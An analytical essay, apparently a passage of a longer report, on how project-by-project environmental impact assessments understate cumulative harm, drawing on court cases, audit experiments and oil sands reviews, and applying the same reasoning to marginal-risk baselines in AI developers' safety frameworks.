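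Both cases mainly concerned effects that would follow from the agency's decision. Cumulative harm is slightly different, because a well can harm the same caribou as the railway whether or not the railway led to it. But the reasoning about separate projects extends easily to such wells, and federal policy has moved in the same direction. In 2020, the White House Council on Environmental Quality wrote the 2004 ruling's reasoning into its regulations and removed cumulative effects from the definition of effects. It restored them in 2022 and repealed all its regulations in 2025. About a month after *Seven County*, several departments, including Interior, Agriculture, Energy and Transportation, issued their own new procedures. American agencies can still choose to study the total harm, but opponents will find it much harder to force them to do so in court.

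In 1999, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that federal officials could not exclude activities from a cumulative assessment on the ground that they were outside federal jurisdiction. The officials had left out such activities when they assessed two bridges over navigable water in Alberta, for which a forestry company needed federal approval. After the ruling, their power of approval still covered only the bridges.

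## Who pays for the assessment and what they want from it

The officials in Alberta had to assess two bridges because a forestry company wanted to build them. In an assessment like this, the developer wants approval at the lowest cost. The consultants it hires to do the studies want to be hired again. The regulator has one application to decide. Even if all of these people are honest, the total harm may get little attention.

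Duinker and Greig criticise the assessments harshly, but they write that many developers care about the environment and use assessment to design better projects, and that only a few may still see it as a hurdle to clear with minimal effort. But a mining company's main purpose is to make a profit, and a highways agency's is to provide roads. When margins or public budgets are tight, developers generally do only what they must to get a favourable decision.

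Developers who pay for their own assessments usually spend little on cumulative effects. A mine developer that studies its own effect on caribou might learn to move an access road away from the calving ground, which improves the project and may prevent an objection. It gets no such benefit from counting other companies' logging roads. Duinker and Greig accept that developers may "legitimately ask" why they should have to care about other companies' future projects. A developer could say that the government should deal with those projects through regional planning, or that later developers should do so in their own assessments. Either would be reasonable, but in a region without a plan, each later developer can also say that the next one should do it.

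Regulators could insist on more, but according to Duinker and Greig, they concentrate on making sure that each project's impacts are acceptably small, and reviewers often understand cumulative effects as poorly as the people who write the assessments. If a thin chapter on cumulative effects is enough for approval, a developer that pays for a thorough one spends more than its competitors for the same permit.

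*Practitioner perspectives on what influences EIA quality* (2001) describes two surveys of assessment practitioners in Western Australia, who named public pressure and regulators' expectations as the main influences on quality and said that time and money also mattered. These are opinions from one state about 25 years ago, about assessments in general. The findings fit Duinker and Greig's account quite well, because if developers do only what they must, quality depends on what regulators and the public demand.

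### Why no single developer pays for a regional study

Even a developer that wanted to do more might not be able to afford it. To use invented figures, suppose Robillard's housing developer in British Columbia's Fraser River Valley plans to clear one hectare beside a stream and has $50,000 for the assessment. A survey of riverside habitat throughout the valley costs $2 million. The survey would cost the same if the developer cleared a hundred hectares, because its price depends on the size of the valley.

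Kennett sees a strong argument for keeping the time and money spent on an assessment in proportion to the project's size and direct effects, and for fitting the work to the developer's schedule where possible. A $2 million survey for one hectare would be out of proportion. But if the valley is losing its habitat one hectare at a time, a rule that is fair to each developer means that no one surveys the whole valley.

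Suppose twenty developers will build in the valley over the next decade, and the $2 million survey would save each of them $150,000 in fieldwork and delays. Together they would save $3 million, so the survey is worth doing. But the first developer would spend $2 million to save $150,000, while the other nineteen would save $2.85 million without paying anything. Each does better by waiting for another to pay, which economists call a free-rider problem. Kennett notes that later developers have their own burden, because they must account for more existing projects, but nothing guarantees that the costs will even out.

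If all twenty developers split the cost, each would pay $100,000 and come out $50,000 ahead. They can't easily agree to this, because they apply in different years and some of the companies may not exist yet. The government can pay first and charge each developer as it applies, which is roughly what Duinker and Greig propose, but fewer developers may apply than expected. If only twelve do, at $100,000 each, the public pays the remaining $800,000.

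A developer may also not want to pay $2 million for a survey that could produce evidence against its own application. The survey might show that most of the valley's riverside habitat is already gone, which would make clearing even one more hectare look serious.

### What consultants say about their clients

Consultants do most of the technical work, and their income depends on developers. *Challenges to EIA consultants whilst dealing with stakeholders in Punjab, Pakistan*, which used interviews and participant observation, found that consultants tended to compromise on quality to keep their firms profitable. Developers there regarded assessment as a hindrance, and the environmental agency lacked the capacity to enforce the law. In a market like that, careful work raises a consultant's costs and offers the client little in return. *Critical challenges to consultants in pursuing quality* (2015)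 reports significant gaps in critical information in assessments from Cambodia, where the law requires developers to use consultants.

Canadian consultants have described more direct pressure. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, interviewed several current and former consultants when the federal government was introducing the act that became law in 2019. They repeatedly suggested that strict rules on scientific integrity could protect professionals who are pressed to change their recommendations to benefit a project. One of them fought over changes to his report until British Columbia's assessment office stepped in and recommended the monitoring system he had originally suggested. That correction depended on the office noticing the dispute. These few interviews aren't enough to establish how often such disputes happen.

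A larger survey covered Australian ecologists and conservation scientists. *Research reveals shocking detail on how Australia's environmental scientists are being silenced*, a summary by the survey's own researchers in The Conversation, reports that around half of the respondents in industry and in government had felt constrained in what they could communicate about threatened species. The similar proportion in government suggests that private clients are evidently not the only source of pressure. One university respondent who wanted to publish an article about the impacts of mining met resistance from the university, which received money from the mining company. The survey asked about communication in general rather than findings in project assessments, and scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

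These accounts are good evidence that pressure exists but weak evidence about how much it changes the findings. A consultant who resented a client's requests might have reached the same conclusion without them. To measure the effect, someone would have to change who pays the assessors and see whether their reports change.

### The auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on environmental audits in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

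The scheme already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants, auditors and regulators all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. So auditors apparently often skipped some of the measurements.

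The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, chosen at random, in a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
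3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants in the ordinary system. The following figures are for particles in boiler smoke, and give the share of readings that fell just within the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

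| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed it. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Based on the table, though, auditors in the reformed system still seem to have recorded too many readings just below the limit.

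Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when they worked under the reformed rules, so the result is hard to explain by the reform attracting more honest auditors. Correcting for the plants' true pollution gives a less precise estimate for these firms, but in the same direction.

The repeat readings also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some of the misreporting made plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Auditors trying to save money can distort a report even when accurate results would benefit the client.

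Plants in the reformed group also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

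The sample was too small to test each of the four changes separately. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy, which suggests this change had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They think the changes depended on one another. Without the repeat readings, for instance, a plant could have undone the effect of the higher fee by paying the auditor on the side.

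This trial tested pollution audits, not forecasts or assessments of cumulative effects. An inspector can repeat a smoke reading the following week, but nobody can check a twenty-year forecast about a caribou herd until long after the consultant has been paid. A regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund but not the prompt repeat readings, and the trial doesn't show how well the first two would work without the third. The temptation also differs, because an auditor has to write something false to report a dirty plant as clean, while a forecaster can choose the more hopeful end of an honest range.

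However, everyone knows that an environmental impact statement is the developer's document, and panels and opponents may examine it closely, whereas the regulator in Gujarat trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them only as a formality. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The direction of the effect probably carries over to project assessments, but the 80% figure does not.

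### An independent assessor for the same project

Suppose the government took the caribou study away from the mining company, gave it to an honest, competent and well-funded assessor with no stake in the outcome, and changed nothing else. The assessor would still have to judge one mine for a panel that can approve or refuse only that mine. Any cause of understatement that remained would come from how the assessment is structured rather than from who conducts it.

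| Cause of understatement | After the change |
|---|---|
| Hopeful forecasts of the project's own effects | Disappears, apart from honest mistakes |
| Excuses for effects above a threshold | Disappears |
| No agreed threshold | Remains |
| Too small an area or too short a period | Shrinks |
| Past losses hidden in the baseline | Shrinks where records exist |
| No record of the earlier state | Remains |
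| Other companies' confidential plans | Shrinks |
| Projects that nobody has planned yet | Remains |
| Small projects exempt from assessment | Remains |
| Nobody responsible for adding up the findings | Remains |
| No power over other projects | Remains |

An independent assessor has no reason to rely on doubtful mitigation, and so would correct a developer's forecast of 10 lost caribou to 20. The assessor also has no reason to explain away every exceeded threshold, as happened in the British Columbia assessments that Murray and colleagues reviewed. But the assessor still has to say how many lost caribou are too many, and according to Kennett, that depends on policy choices about what the region is for. An independent biologist has no more authority to make those choices than the mining company does, though the biologist is less likely to make them to suit the project.

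Money and independence both reduce some of the causes of understatement. A better-funded assessor can afford to study a larger area and search the archives. A logging company may be more willing to show its plans to an assessor who doesn't compete with it and can keep them confidential. The Joint Review Panel for the Site C dam was independent of BC Hydro and included the older dams in its assessment, though it had too little data to make more than a qualitative judgement.

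Enough money also solves part of the problem of missing baseline data, but nobody can now survey the Northwest Territories as they were before the first diamond mine.

Independence also does not prevent ordinary errors. Yukon's assessment board, not a mining company, relied on wildlife maps that omitted entire herds. At Necton, the developer reported the combined effect of its two wind farms, but officials put off considering it.

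The remaining causes have little to do with who does the study. Our assessor could find the region's existing well sites on satellite images and include them in the total, but the next well site would still need no assessment. Forty honest assessors could each report an insignificant loss of caribou without anyone adding up the losses, and the panel would still have power over only the mine.

Using an independent assessor would also have a drawback. The developers whom Duinker and Greig praise use assessment while they are designing the project, when they can still move a road. An outsider who receives finished plans may find the same problem too late. A government could avoid this by leaving the design studies to the developer's consultants and having the independent assessor only forecast the total harm and judge its significance.

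Giving every project its own well-funded assessor would also be wasteful. For twenty projects in the Fraser Valley, the government might pay for twenty versions of the same $2 million survey. It could save money by doing the survey once and letting all twenty assessors use it. But the government would then be running a regional study, and the assessors would no longer be starting from a single project.

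## What comparisons of predicted and actual totals show

A government with a regional survey could also use it to check developers' earlier forecasts. The argument that developers understate total harm rests mostly on arithmetic, court cases and experts' reading of documents. To measure the understatement, someone would have to collect the separate predictions for one region and one valued component and compare them with what happened.

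This is harder than it sounds. Say a caribou herd has fallen from 1,000 animals to 600, and the developers whose projects went through assessment had predicted losses that add up to 150. It would be tempting to conclude that they understated the harm by 250 animals. But disease may have killed some of the caribou, and nobody assessed many of the roads and wells. With invented figures:

| Cause of the loss | Caribou |
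|---|---|
| Disease and hard winters | 50 |
| Activities that nobody assessed | 100 |
| Assessed projects | 250 |
| All causes | 400 |

People caused 350 of these losses and the assessments predicted 150, so 200 are missing. Half of the missing losses come from activities that never had an assessment, and better forecasting by the developers would not have caught them. The other half are errors in the forecasts. (If harms interact, as they do for the two projects on the stream, the split between assessed and unassessed activities depends on who came first.)

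A researcher comparing predicted and actual totals for a caribou herd needs a count from before the first project and an estimate of how the herd would have fared if nobody had built anything. The forecasts must all be in numbers of caribou, and each must start from the state of the herd when the developer applied. The researcher also has to leave out forecasts for approved projects that never went ahead.

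A cheaper test would be to compare the herd size that one developer's cumulative chapter predicted for twenty years later with a count of the herd at that time. This would check the predicted total directly, but it couldn't show which project or omission caused any error.

Nobody seems to have published the full test for any region. The closest studies each supply part of it.

### Why there is so little to compare

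A predicted total can be compared with the actual one only if the assessment gives a number. If an assessor predicted a "moderate" effect on caribou in 2005, a count of 600 animals in 2025 can't prove the prediction wrong. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* (2022) cites reviews of American and British impact statements, which found that only a minority addressed cumulative effects, and only qualitatively. In one of those reviews, by Hague and colleagues, 16% of the cumulative assessments discussed how different pressures interact, and none estimated the combined risk.

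The actual outcome is often missing too. Alberta's oil sands, where companies extract heavy oil from sand, have had a large monitoring programme. But according to the Government of Canada's *Executive summary of scientific integrity peer review of oil sands monitoring*, nobody had regularly analysed the full set of data on biodiversity and land disturbance from 2012 to 2015, or else the analysis was not readily available. *Empirical EIA with Long Term Wildlife Monitoring* covers a longer period, from 2002 to 2012, but only at one developer's adjoining oil sands projects, so it cannot show whether predictions of the regional total were accurate.

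Researchers therefore mostly audit documents. They compare assessments with a list of what a good assessment should contain, which they can do as soon as a developer publishes its statement. The 2001 review of 12 Canadian assessments by Baxter, Ross and Spaling is one such audit. *To what standard?*, Baxter's 2001 master's thesis at the University of Calgary, also evaluated Canadian practice against a standard. An audit can show that assessors fell short of a standard, but not how much harm they missed, such as the number of caribou lost, because meeting the standard doesn't determine whether the predicted total is right.

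The audits and expert judgements are also not fully independent of each other. William Ross supervised Baxter's thesis, co-wrote the 2001 review, and later worked with Therivel on the comparison of Canadian and British practice. Duinker and Greig, who wrote from career experience, cite the 2001 review in support. Because the four critical publications have overlapping authors and cases, they should not count as four separate measurements, although these people know the field well and may all be right.

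More audits have followed. *Trends, issues and insights in cumulative effects assessment*, a review of the academic literature, notes that studies of selected cases have appeared quite regularly. The selection of cases is another weakness, since a researcher interested in bad practice may choose notorious projects.

### Thirty oil sands assessments

A review by Campbell and colleagues in *Environmental Reviews* comes closer to a test because it covers many projects of the same kind in one region. It examined how oil sands companies predicted effects on wildlife in 30 assessments they filed between 2004 and 2017. Global News' *‘Making this up:’ Study says oilsands assessments marred by weak science* (2019) reports the main findings.

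The 30 assessments covered 35 species, but only moose appeared in all of them, and only ten species appeared in more than half. For most species, nobody could add up the total predicted loss even if each prediction were perfect, because many developers made no prediction. The differences in which species were studied are hard to justify on biological grounds, because the projects were similar and close together.

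The assessors used 316 mathematical models of habitat, about ten per assessment. Each model rates land for a species based on features such as forest type, and the assessor then calculates how much highly rated land the project would remove. The models gave different results 82% of the time. Definitions of wildlife habitat also differed between some assessments, so one developer's 500 hectares of lost moose habitat might be 300 or 800 under its neighbour's definition. The projects' marginal contributions could not be properly added up because habitat was not a common unit across the assessments.

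Together, the 30 projects disturbed nearly 9,000 square kilometres of land, an average of about 300 each. About half of this land was high-quality habitat.

Only 33 of the 316 models had an independent check, against field data or by a separate statistical method. Assessments that included such checks were about twice as likely to predict serious, lasting harm. This comparison is the review's closest measure of understatement. If the checked and unchecked assessments covered similar land and projects, and if the checks made predictions more accurate, the unchecked assessments missed about half the cases of serious harm.

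Neither condition is certain. A company may pay for field checks because it already expects trouble, for instance on land with a rare species, and the true harm would be greater in the checked group. A more conscientious company may also be franker about everything. Checks of a habitat model usually test whether animals use the land it rates highly, not whether they disappeared after the mine opened. Adam Ford, one of the researchers, told Global News that with so much variation and so little checking, there was no way to tell which assessments were more accurate.

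The review is strong evidence that the 30 sets of predictions could not be combined into a regional total for most wildlife. The evidence is weaker on whether the predictions overstated or understated harm, although the one relevant comparison suggests they understated it.

### A territory approved piece by piece

Unlike the oil sands review, which has only predictions, the Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) has only an outcome. To decide whether the province had broken its treaty with the Blueberry River First Nations, Justice Burke had to establish how much industry there was in their territory, which covers about 38,000 square kilometres in the northeast of the province. The trial took about 160 days, and each side cross-examined the other's experts on the maps.

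An atlas made almost entirely from the province's own data recorded 19,974 oil and gas wells there in January 2016. The well sites covered 10,482 hectares, or about half a hectare each. The average site therefore took up roughly one seven-millionth of the territory, and all the sites together took up less than 0.3%. Adding roads, pipelines, seismic lines (strips that crews clear to search for oil and gas), logged areas and farmland brought the industrial footprint to 13%.

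Animals and hunters may avoid the land around a road or a well as well as the site itself. Analysts allow for this with a buffer. A computer draws a line at a fixed distance around every feature and measures the area inside. Justice Burke accepted these results from two sets of data:

| Share of the territory | January 2016 | September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 250 metres of a disturbance | 73% | 85% |
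| Within 500 metres of a disturbance | 84% | 91% |

The 2018 data also included trails, recreation sites and communities, so new development may explain only part of the rise.

Many tiny sites can affect a large total area once buffers are included. A square half-hectare site with a 250-metre buffer covers about 27 hectares. If no buffers overlapped, the wells would affect about 14% of the territory instead of 0.3%. A developer can accurately report the land it clears and still leave out most of the land it affects. The right buffer width depends on the species. The atlas used buffers of up to 500 metres, while the province's cumulative effects framework treats moose habitat as disturbed within a kilometre of a road or major industrial development.

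The province argued, however, that people can still hunt in a clearcut, and that some disturbances are temporary or don't harm wildlife. It was partly right, since moose were stable or increasing in two southern districts with many farms and towns, apparently because wolves and bears stay away from people. The judge accepted this but still found that moose had declined across most of the territory, including the districts where Blueberry members mainly hunt.

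According to the evidence, the land in one of those districts, unit 7-45, could support about 5,300 moose but held only 1,400. In the province's survey there, the count was 65% lower than in 2006, but the 2006 survey had used a mix of methods. The count was 35% lower than in 1998, when the methods were similar to the recent ones. If both figures were right, there would have been nearly twice as many moose in 2006 as in 1998, which suggests that the change of method affected the count. Even in this thoroughly argued case, the estimated percentage loss is almost twice as large when measured from 2006 as from 1998.

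The province also suggested that moose had been unnaturally numerous in the mid-twentieth century because people were killing wolves, and that their numbers were now returning to normal. A test of predictions has to address such claims about what would have happened without the projects. Justice Burke rejected the province's explanation because wolf control had stopped at least ten years before Blueberry members noticed the decline, and the province had offered no evidence of how much difference it had made. She concluded that human disturbance, including industrial damage to habitat, had caused the losses.

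There is no set of predictions to compare with these outcomes. The judge found that the province had allowed extensive development over many years without assessing its cumulative impacts, and small projects that are exempt from assessment produce no forecasts. *The Interacting Axes of Environmental, Health, and Social Justice Cumulative Impacts*, a case study of the Blueberry River First Nations, goes further, describing Canadian environmental assessment as leaving out the combined impact of projects altogether. That is wrong about the law, because the federal statute requires developers to consider combined impact, but it is close to what the court found had happened in this territory.

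*Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) uses "piecemeal infringement" to describe how officials issued approvals one at a time until Blueberry members no longer had enough suitable land to exercise their treaty rights. The court judgment established that this can happen, on evidence the government had every reason to contest, but not whether individual developers had forecast their own effects badly.

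A researcher could get further with the same region. The province and seven First Nations have been building a shared disturbance dataset there, and surveys have included moose for several decades. The researcher would still have to go through the applications for unit 7-45, extract what each developer predicted for moose, and count how many predicted nothing.

### When the total is too high

Cumulative assessments can also overstate the total, most clearly for offshore wind farms. Developers in the United Kingdom often apply before they have chosen their turbines, so they ask for permission to build any of a range of designs and assess the most harmful one. This is sensible caution for one wind farm, but the next developer may add up the worst cases of all the earlier ones. That sum can be too high because companies often build less than the maximum. Larger turbines let them generate the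 same power with fewer machines.

Suppose five wind farms each have permission for 100 turbines, and each turbine would kill one seabird a year. A sixth developer who adds up the permits will report 500 deaths a year from the existing farms. If each company builds only 60 turbines, and each turbine still kills one bird a year, the true figure is 300 and the assessment has overstated the existing harm by two thirds.

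The sixth developer could correct this by counting only the turbines that have been built. However, the older permits may still allow the other companies to build the rest, and an assessor who ignores 200 permitted turbines is open to challenge. An assessor can also overstate the total when combining different kinds of harm, because the worst case for each may come from a different design, and a company can build only one. The design with the most turbines may be worst for birds, while the one with the largest foundations may be worst for porpoises because of construction noise.

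Overstating the harm from other projects doesn't necessarily count against a developer, because it makes the developer's own share look smaller. If a sixth wind farm would kill 60 birds a year and the other five kill 300, its share of the combined deaths is 17%. If its developer reports that the others kill 500, that share appears to be 11%. But where the regulator enforces a limit on the total, the developer has a strong interest in reporting a lower one.

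The measured example comes from gas wells in the Blueberry territory. The province objected that the atlas counted approved projects that companies hadn't carried out, including pipelines, wells and logging. It hired Ann Blyth, a spatial data expert, to respond to the oil and gas analysis by Blueberry's expert, Brian Klinkenberg. She compared the mapped features in 96 squares of land with aerial and satellite images. The map showed too much disturbance in 41.7% of the squares (about 40) and too little in 24% (about 23), so the records did overstate disturbance more often than they understated it.

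Under cross-examination, Blyth agreed that she had marked a square as overstated if a single feature was missing from the image. If the map had five features and she could find only four, the square counted as overstated, although industry had plainly disturbed it. Most of the error she measured was therefore in the number of features, and it can't be converted into a share of the land.

Worst-case permits can distort forecasts of bird deaths at wind farms far more than unbuilt wells distorted the atlas. Removing one unbuilt well from a crowded map hardly changes the area within 250 metres of industry, because most of the land around that well is also close to something else. But the forecast total of bird deaths falls by all the deaths predicted for a turbine when that turbine is removed.

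Blyth and Klinkenberg also gave different figures for how much of the territory had any oil and gas features. He divided it into squares of five kilometres by five (2,500 hectares each) and found features in 90.8% of them. She used smaller squares and found features in 56.4%. She agreed that both results were correct. One well is enough to mark a whole square as affected, so someone who quoted only the 90.8% would exaggerate the extent of the damage, just as a developer can understate it by choosing a larger study area.

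Both kinds of overstatement are errors in counting other people's projects. A total can be too high for that reason and still omit exempt roads and old losses, so neither kind refutes the critics of project-level assessment. But they show that being cautious at every step doesn't produce an accurate total, and that it isn't safe to assume cumulative assessments understate harm in every industry.

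### The defence of project-level assessment

George Hegmann, who led the writing of Canada's 1999 practitioners' guide, and Tony Yarranton point instead to decision-making. Both worked for consulting firms in Calgary, so they know the practice from the inside and have a stake in it. In *Alchemy to reason* (2011), they say cumulative assessment can inform both the planning and regulatory frameworks that governments must set up to keep development in line with society's goals and the decision to approve or refuse each project. They argue that assessment can't become more successful unless decision-making improves too, and that progress is "painfully slow on both fronts".

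If the government has never decided how many caribou it wants to keep, a more exact total won't settle whether the minister should approve the mine. When the minister approves it anyway, critics may blame the assessment for a result that came from a political choice, or from the government's failure to make one.

The second part of the defence concerns how officials can use an imperfect assessment. In *Going Beyond Cumulative Effects Assessments Through Effective Decision Making*, Hegmann and Yarranton draw on project reviews in western Canada to argue that decision-makers may look past the information they are given and consider more broadly whether a project is acceptable. The Site C panel did roughly this when it took account of the older dams. On this view, the developer's assessment is one piece of evidence, and the decision-maker is responsible for judging the total harm.

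Defenders can also argue that the government has the most power over a developer during a project review, because the developer still needs a permit. The review also deals with a specific site and design, for which a regional plan may be too coarse. A regional study doesn't help if nobody uses it, as happened with the framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine. Nobody has fully tested predictions against outcomes, so the critics haven't shown how large the errors are.

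That last argument is fair, but the lack of a test doesn't support the assessments either. Nobody can run the test, partly because developers choose different species, use incompatible models and often give no number. A method that produced comparable forecasts would be much easier to defend.

The critics' best answer to the rest of the defence is that officials often don't take responsibility for the total. In the Blueberry case, a ministry sold companies the underground rights to oil and gas, and a separate commission issued permits for the wells. The ministry's witness said selling the rights had no immediate physical effect on the land. The commission's witness said the sale signalled that the area might be developed. Justice Burke concluded that one agency believed the other would consider treaty rights, while the other believed this had already been done or wasn't necessary.

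These decisions concerned rights and permits, and full environmental assessments may get more attention. But each agency was relying on someone else to look beyond the documents it had been given, and the defence depends on someone doing so. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), in a comment on the judgment, blames the outcome on a provincial approach that was fragmented, unaccountable, unenforceable and prone to delay.

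According to the review by Campbell and colleagues, the regulator approved 91% of the 1,681 oil sands applications it had received since December 2013 and denied 1%. The researchers wrote that it was unclear whether reporting harm to wildlife affected approval. Many applications may have been routine, and companies may have dropped or improved their worst proposals before applying, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But it gives little sign that officials regularly refuse projects because of the regional total.

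Kennett would agree with Hegmann and Yarranton that governments need to change how they decide, as would Duinker and Greig. They differ over how to interpret project assessments in the meantime. If only a government can set limits for a region, and it hasn't, a finding that one more mine is "not significant" is a judgement about the mine, and officials shouldn't treat it as evidence that the region can bear another.

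## The baselines in AI developers' marginal-risk rules

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, whereas a mining company sends its finding of "not significant" to a minister, who decides whether the mine goes ahead. Before releasing a new model, a developer judges, under rules it wrote, whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards are good enough.

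Such a set of rules is called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and sixteen companies committed to the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve frameworks in its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Under a typical framework, an AI developer first checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic science degree make and use biological or chemical weapons. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers or protection against theft of the model. The developer then judges whether the model is acceptable with those safeguards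 in place.

An AI developer can consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, at both steps. At the first, the developer asks how much more the model helps an attacker than the tools the attacker would otherwise use. At the second, it may ask what a filter achieves if a competitor's model answers the questions the filter blocks.

### Two control groups

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task, and its result depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, researchers ask novices to carry out laboratory work that stands in for making a weapon. With the new model, 12 out of 100 succeed. In the control groups, 5 out of 100 succeed with only a search engine from before modern chatbots, and 11 out of 100 succeed with the best chatbot already on the market. It is therefore correct to say that the new model adds seven successes compared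 with the search engine, or one compared with the existing chatbot.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first comparison a pre-AI baseline and the second a post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems. Their example is a world with only 2023-level technology, though chatbots existed in 2023, so the name is slightly misleading. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' frameworks and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. If a developer reports only that its model gives "no significant uplift", a reader can't tell whether that means seven successes or one.

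*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers still use different baselines, with some comparing their models to human performance.

### Eight releases at 10% each

A post-AI baseline moves each time somebody releases a better model. Suppose a framework allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10% over the best model available. The chance starts at 5%, and every release uses the full allowance:

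| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Rise over the best earlier model | Rise over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 5.0% | | |
| 1 | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 10.7% | 10% | 114% |

After n releases, the attacker's chance is 1.1ⁿ times the original. After eight, it has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), yet no assessment has shown an increase of more than 10%. If four AI developers take turns, each has released only two of the eight models.

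This works like the ten projects that each cleared 7% of the remaining habitat, except that the steps get bigger instead of smaller. The first release adds half a percentage point and the eighth adds almost a full point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a similar reason, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. With a limit of half a percentage point per release, eight releases would take the chance from 5% to 9%. The rise is slower and the increases can be added up, but the limit still doesn't cap the total.

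The 10% figure is invented. The frameworks use words such as "meaningful" and "small" rather than percentages, and an AI developer may release a model that adds nothing. The risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage they do, as well as on their chance of success.

A step of this size would be almost impossible to measure anyway. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to tell a 5.5% success rate from a 5% one (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level), but only about 350 in each group to tell 10.7% from 5%. As with the 1% test at Terra Nova, the limit is smaller than the change that the measurement can detect. The accumulated change is much easier to detect than any single step, but only an assessor who still uses the old baseline will look for it.

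The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Risk creep occurs when many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together create significant risk. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

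### What the frameworks of 2025 compared

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, looked for one kind of post-AI baseline, the models of competing companies, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). As of October 2025 they counted thirteen published frameworks, at least six of which referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The six belonged to the Forum members just listed.

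Three of the six used different baselines at the two steps:

| Framework | Baseline for the capability threshold | When the company may weaken safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The world as of 2023 | Another AI developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Another AI developer has a model past a threshold without comparable safeguards |
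| Google DeepMind, version 3 | A world without generative AI | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |

The first column is close to a pre-AI baseline in all three cases, but its scope is limited. OpenAI's date applies to its "High" threshold for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats. As METR quotes it, the higher "Critical" threshold has no comparison date. Google DeepMind's wording applies to its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

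Under a fixed baseline, a dangerous model still counts as dangerous after competitors have released ten similar ones. But the AI developer may then apply weaker safeguards because those ten models exist.

The reason Anthropic gave in the policy was that if another company passed a threshold without equivalent protection, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the authorities. The broader clause dates from October 2024.

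Anthropic's clause also applied when a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned that if companies counted competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Two companies with this clause could both weaken their safeguards because each expected the other to pass a threshold soon.

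OpenAI attached more conditions. It had to "rigorously confirm" that the other company's model existed and lacked comparable safeguards. It could then adjust its own safeguards only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it announced the change publicly, and if it stayed more protective than the other company and shared information to prove it. If OpenAI's safeguards rate nine out of ten and the competitor's rate two, the last condition alone would allow a drop to three. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

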